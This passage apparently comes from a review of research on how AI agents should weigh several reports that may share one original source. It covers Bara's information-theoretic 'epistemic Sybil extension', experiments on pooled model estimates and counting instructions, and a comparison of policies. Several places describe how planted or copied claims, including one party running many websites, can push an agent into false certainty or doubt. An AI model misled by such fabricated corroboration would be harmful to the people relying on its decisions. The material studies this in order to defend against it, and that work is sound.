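An agent can use the formula only if it knows the correlation. Bara examines what happens when it has nothing but the reports themselves. The paper calls the original observation or document behind one or more reports an evidence root. It also extends the idea of a Sybil attack from invented identities to invented support. A new report Z is an epistemic Sybil extension if:

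I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Θ is the unknown fact and R is the set of reports the agent already has. The expression measures how much Z reveals about Θ to someone who already knows R. A translation, summary or newly argued version of an old report can score zero. Even without an attacker, an agent that sends one document to three helpers and collects their summaries can mistake its own copies for confirmation. Reports that share a root can still each add information, as when two journalists take different facts from the same court file.

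Suppose two reports agree, and each is right 70% of the time. The agent's confidence should be 0.700 if the second report is a copy of the first, and 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845, if it is independent. The agent sees the same two reports either way. Bara proves from this that no rule based only on the reports and their accuracy can be right in both cases. Any such rule will be off by at least 0.072 in one of them.

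The agent can still weigh the two cases by how likely they are. In the booking example, buying has an expected loss of $30 if the reports are copies and about $15.50 if they are independent, while asking costs $20. The agent should therefore buy only if the chance of copying, given that the reports agree, is below about 31%. It must estimate that chance from something other than the text, and the estimate should be higher wherever someone would profit from planting the claim.

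Bara also shows that one root has a ceiling. However many reports people or models produce from a document, together they cannot contain more information about the world than the document does. The paper works this out for numerical estimates. The document misses the true value by an error with variance σ², and each reader adds a reading error with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, the average of m readings has the error variance:

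σ² + ν² / m

Reading the same document more times reduces the error from misreading it but not the error in the document itself, just as adding jurors corrects misreadings of the evidence but not misleading evidence. If both errors have a variance of 1, a single reading has an error variance of 2. Averaging 32 readings of one document reduces it to 1.03, while averaging single readings of 32 independent documents reduces it to 0.06.

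### One memo, thirty-two readings

To test this, Bara had a small Haiku-class model from Anthropic read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave figures for three parts of the business in different forms, and the model had to combine them into a total. The memos were somewhat wrong about the true revenue. A formula then pooled the model's estimates into an interval meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The intervals therefore measure the effect of the pooling rule, not the model's stated confidence.

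When the formula treated the estimates as independent, increasing the number of readings of one memo from 1 to 32 cut the share of intervals that contained the truth from 0.940 to 0.263. The typical error grew from about the size the formula predicted to more than five times the predicted size. A second formula, which accounted for the estimates' shared source, kept the share between 0.850 and 0.940.

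Bara next held the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, the share was 0.400 for the formula that assumed independence and 0.860 for the one that tracked roots. With 16 memos, one for each report, the share was 0.927 for both. Having 16 reports did no harm when each had its own memo, so the damage came from treating dependent reports as independent.

Tracking roots was not quite enough, because the model tended to repeat the same mistakes when it reread a memo. On a separate set of memos, its errors on repeated readings had a correlation of 0.719. Correcting for this correlation brought the share back to between 0.940 and 0.953, although Bara tried the correction only after seeing the simpler formula fall short. Together, the memo's own error and the model's repeated mistakes imply a correlation of about 0.81 between estimates. By the effective-number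 formula, 32 readings of one memo were worth about 1.2 independent reports.

The last experiment tested a filter that groups reports by the similarity of their explanations and counts each group once. Bara replaced the model's explanations with template text in similar or different styles, without changing the estimates. With four reports, changing the style altered the average number of groups by 1.4, while changing the true number of roots from one to four altered it by only 0.04, which could be due to chance. The test was deliberately artificial, as the templates described the task in general terms and contained almost nothing that could reveal a report's root. The result shows that wording can mislead such a filter, but real articles contain names, dates and figures, which helped Metales and colleagues' detector recognise most rewrites.

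### The price of counting each source once

Telling the model to count each source once is an obvious remedy for the danger of treating copies as independent. Shao and colleagues measured what is lost by doing this when the reports from one source are not exact copies. In their problems, each of two sources holds a value that may be wrong and makes three reports of it, which may contain further errors. Every report is right 65% of the time, but the correlation between reports from the same source varies. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth.

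| Correlation within the source | Exact worth | Effective-number formula | Correct confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 65.0% |

The weight of each additional report falls quickly when sources are correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, the second report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth.

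Shao and colleagues then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. When reports are independent, this discards four good reports out of six. If all six support a claim, an agent starting from even odds should be 97.6% confident that it is true. Following the instruction, it would be only 77.5% confident, so the booking agent would needlessly ask a person.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol lost accuracy because they followed the instruction. Without it, Opus 5.5 gave almost exactly the correct probability on 743 of the 744 problems with independent reports, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on all of them. When given the instruction, both models gave the answer it called for on all 744 problems. The average squared distance between their answers and the correct probability rose from practically zero to 0.044, or a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

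GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, initially gave the evidence too little weight. It often repeated the starting probability stated in the problem and made no adjustment for the reports. On the problems with independent reports, its squared error was 0.079. The instruction lowered this to 0.065 even though it warned against giving evidence too much weight, because it moved Luna towards the evidence often enough to help. Luna didn't learn to count sources properly. Its answers matched the rule on only 165 of the 744 problems, and in 164 of those the rule's answer happened to be the starting probability. At the other levels of dependence, Luna's improvement could be due to chance.

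Claude Haiku 5.5 is closer to the kind of model the instruction is meant for, since it gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation. The instruction made it less accurate when the correlation between sources was 0 or 0.3, and more accurate when it was 0.6 or 1. An operator can therefore best choose a counting rule by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the rule, on problems that resemble the model's real work, rather than by checking whether the model obeys the rule.

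A gentler note did almost no harm. It said that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both errors. But with fully dependent reports, where help was most needed, it reduced Haiku's squared error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction.

The best models' precision also depended on exact information. With exact numbers describing the dependence, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability on all 998 problems. In an exploratory follow-up, Shao and colleagues replaced those numbers with one of four verbal levels, and the models came that close on only 319 and 435 problems, respectively. The follow-up also ran later and, for Opus, through a different service, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. A search engine doesn't provide either kind of information about dependence.

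### Choosing a policy

An agent with several matching reports has six broad options, and each can produce both kinds of error.

| Policy | What it assumes | Route to false certainty | Route to false uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count reports | Errors are independent | Copies and shared mistakes add weight | Copies of a false denial outweigh a true report |
| Count sources | Reports from one source are copies, and different sources are independent | One party runs several sources | The agent discards new evidence from a source it has already counted |
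| Discount by estimated dependence | The agent can estimate the correlation | The estimate is too low | The estimate is too high |
| Require authenticated provenance | Records are true and complete | Sources share an influence that nobody recorded | Honest sources have no records |
| Seek a different kind of check | The check does not share the first sources' errors | Both depend on the same hidden root | The check is unavailable or too noisy |
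| Abstain | The agent can recognise when it is likely to be wrong | The agent is confident in a false answer and acts | Planted doubts make it decline |

Shao and colleagues calculated the average squared error of several simple counting rules before running any model. Their results show why neither counting reports nor counting sources is always safer.

| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
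| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Use each source's first report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Use the majority of each source's reports | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

The majority rule beats the first-report rule at every level of dependence below full, because a source's first report may contradict its other two. It also beats counting every report at every level above 0. An agent that must count each source once should therefore read everything the source has published on the question before assigning its vote. These figures assume that the agent knows which reports share a source and that nobody is lying on purpose, and all three rules fail against someone who runs ten websites.

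Discounting works better than any fixed count if the estimate of dependence is good. When there is no estimate, Bara recommends conservative methods that engineers developed for combining measurements with unknown correlations. One of these, covariance intersection, never gives a result more precise than the measurements would support, whatever their correlation. It therefore treats two equally precise measurements that might be copies as no more precise than one. If the measurements were in fact independent, this overstates the uncertainty.

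Authenticated provenance replaces the estimate with a record of where each report came from. This record can show that two articles descend from one press release, but it can't prove that articles with different recorded roots are independent, because both may depend on a source that nobody recorded. A statement with a genuine signature can also be false. If independent reports earn more influence, publishers gain by hiding what they copied, and Bara considers how to design a system that rewards honest records an open problem. Privacy is another difficulty, because a journalist may want to show that two reports have separate sources without naming either source. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs might allow this.

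A different kind of check often adds more than another source of the same kind. The ten pages with a correlation of 0.5 justify a confidence of about 76%. An eleventh such page would add about 0.2 percentage points, while an independent check no more reliable than one of those pages would raise the agent's confidence to about 85%, enough to buy the ticket. That check might be the airline's own conditions for a refund rule, or a test run for a piece of code. But the agent needs a reason to believe that the new check would not fail in the same way as the existing sources. Synthetix's price feed, for example, seemed separate but was probably taking its price from Uniswap.

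If no such check is available, the agent can abstain, but its confidence is a poor guide to when it should. In Lin and colleagues' tests, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. The agent could instead abstain from high-stakes or irreversible actions when it cannot trace the claim behind them to more than one original source. If it applied this rule to every claim, it would abstain on many true ones that only one witness, laboratory or official record can support.
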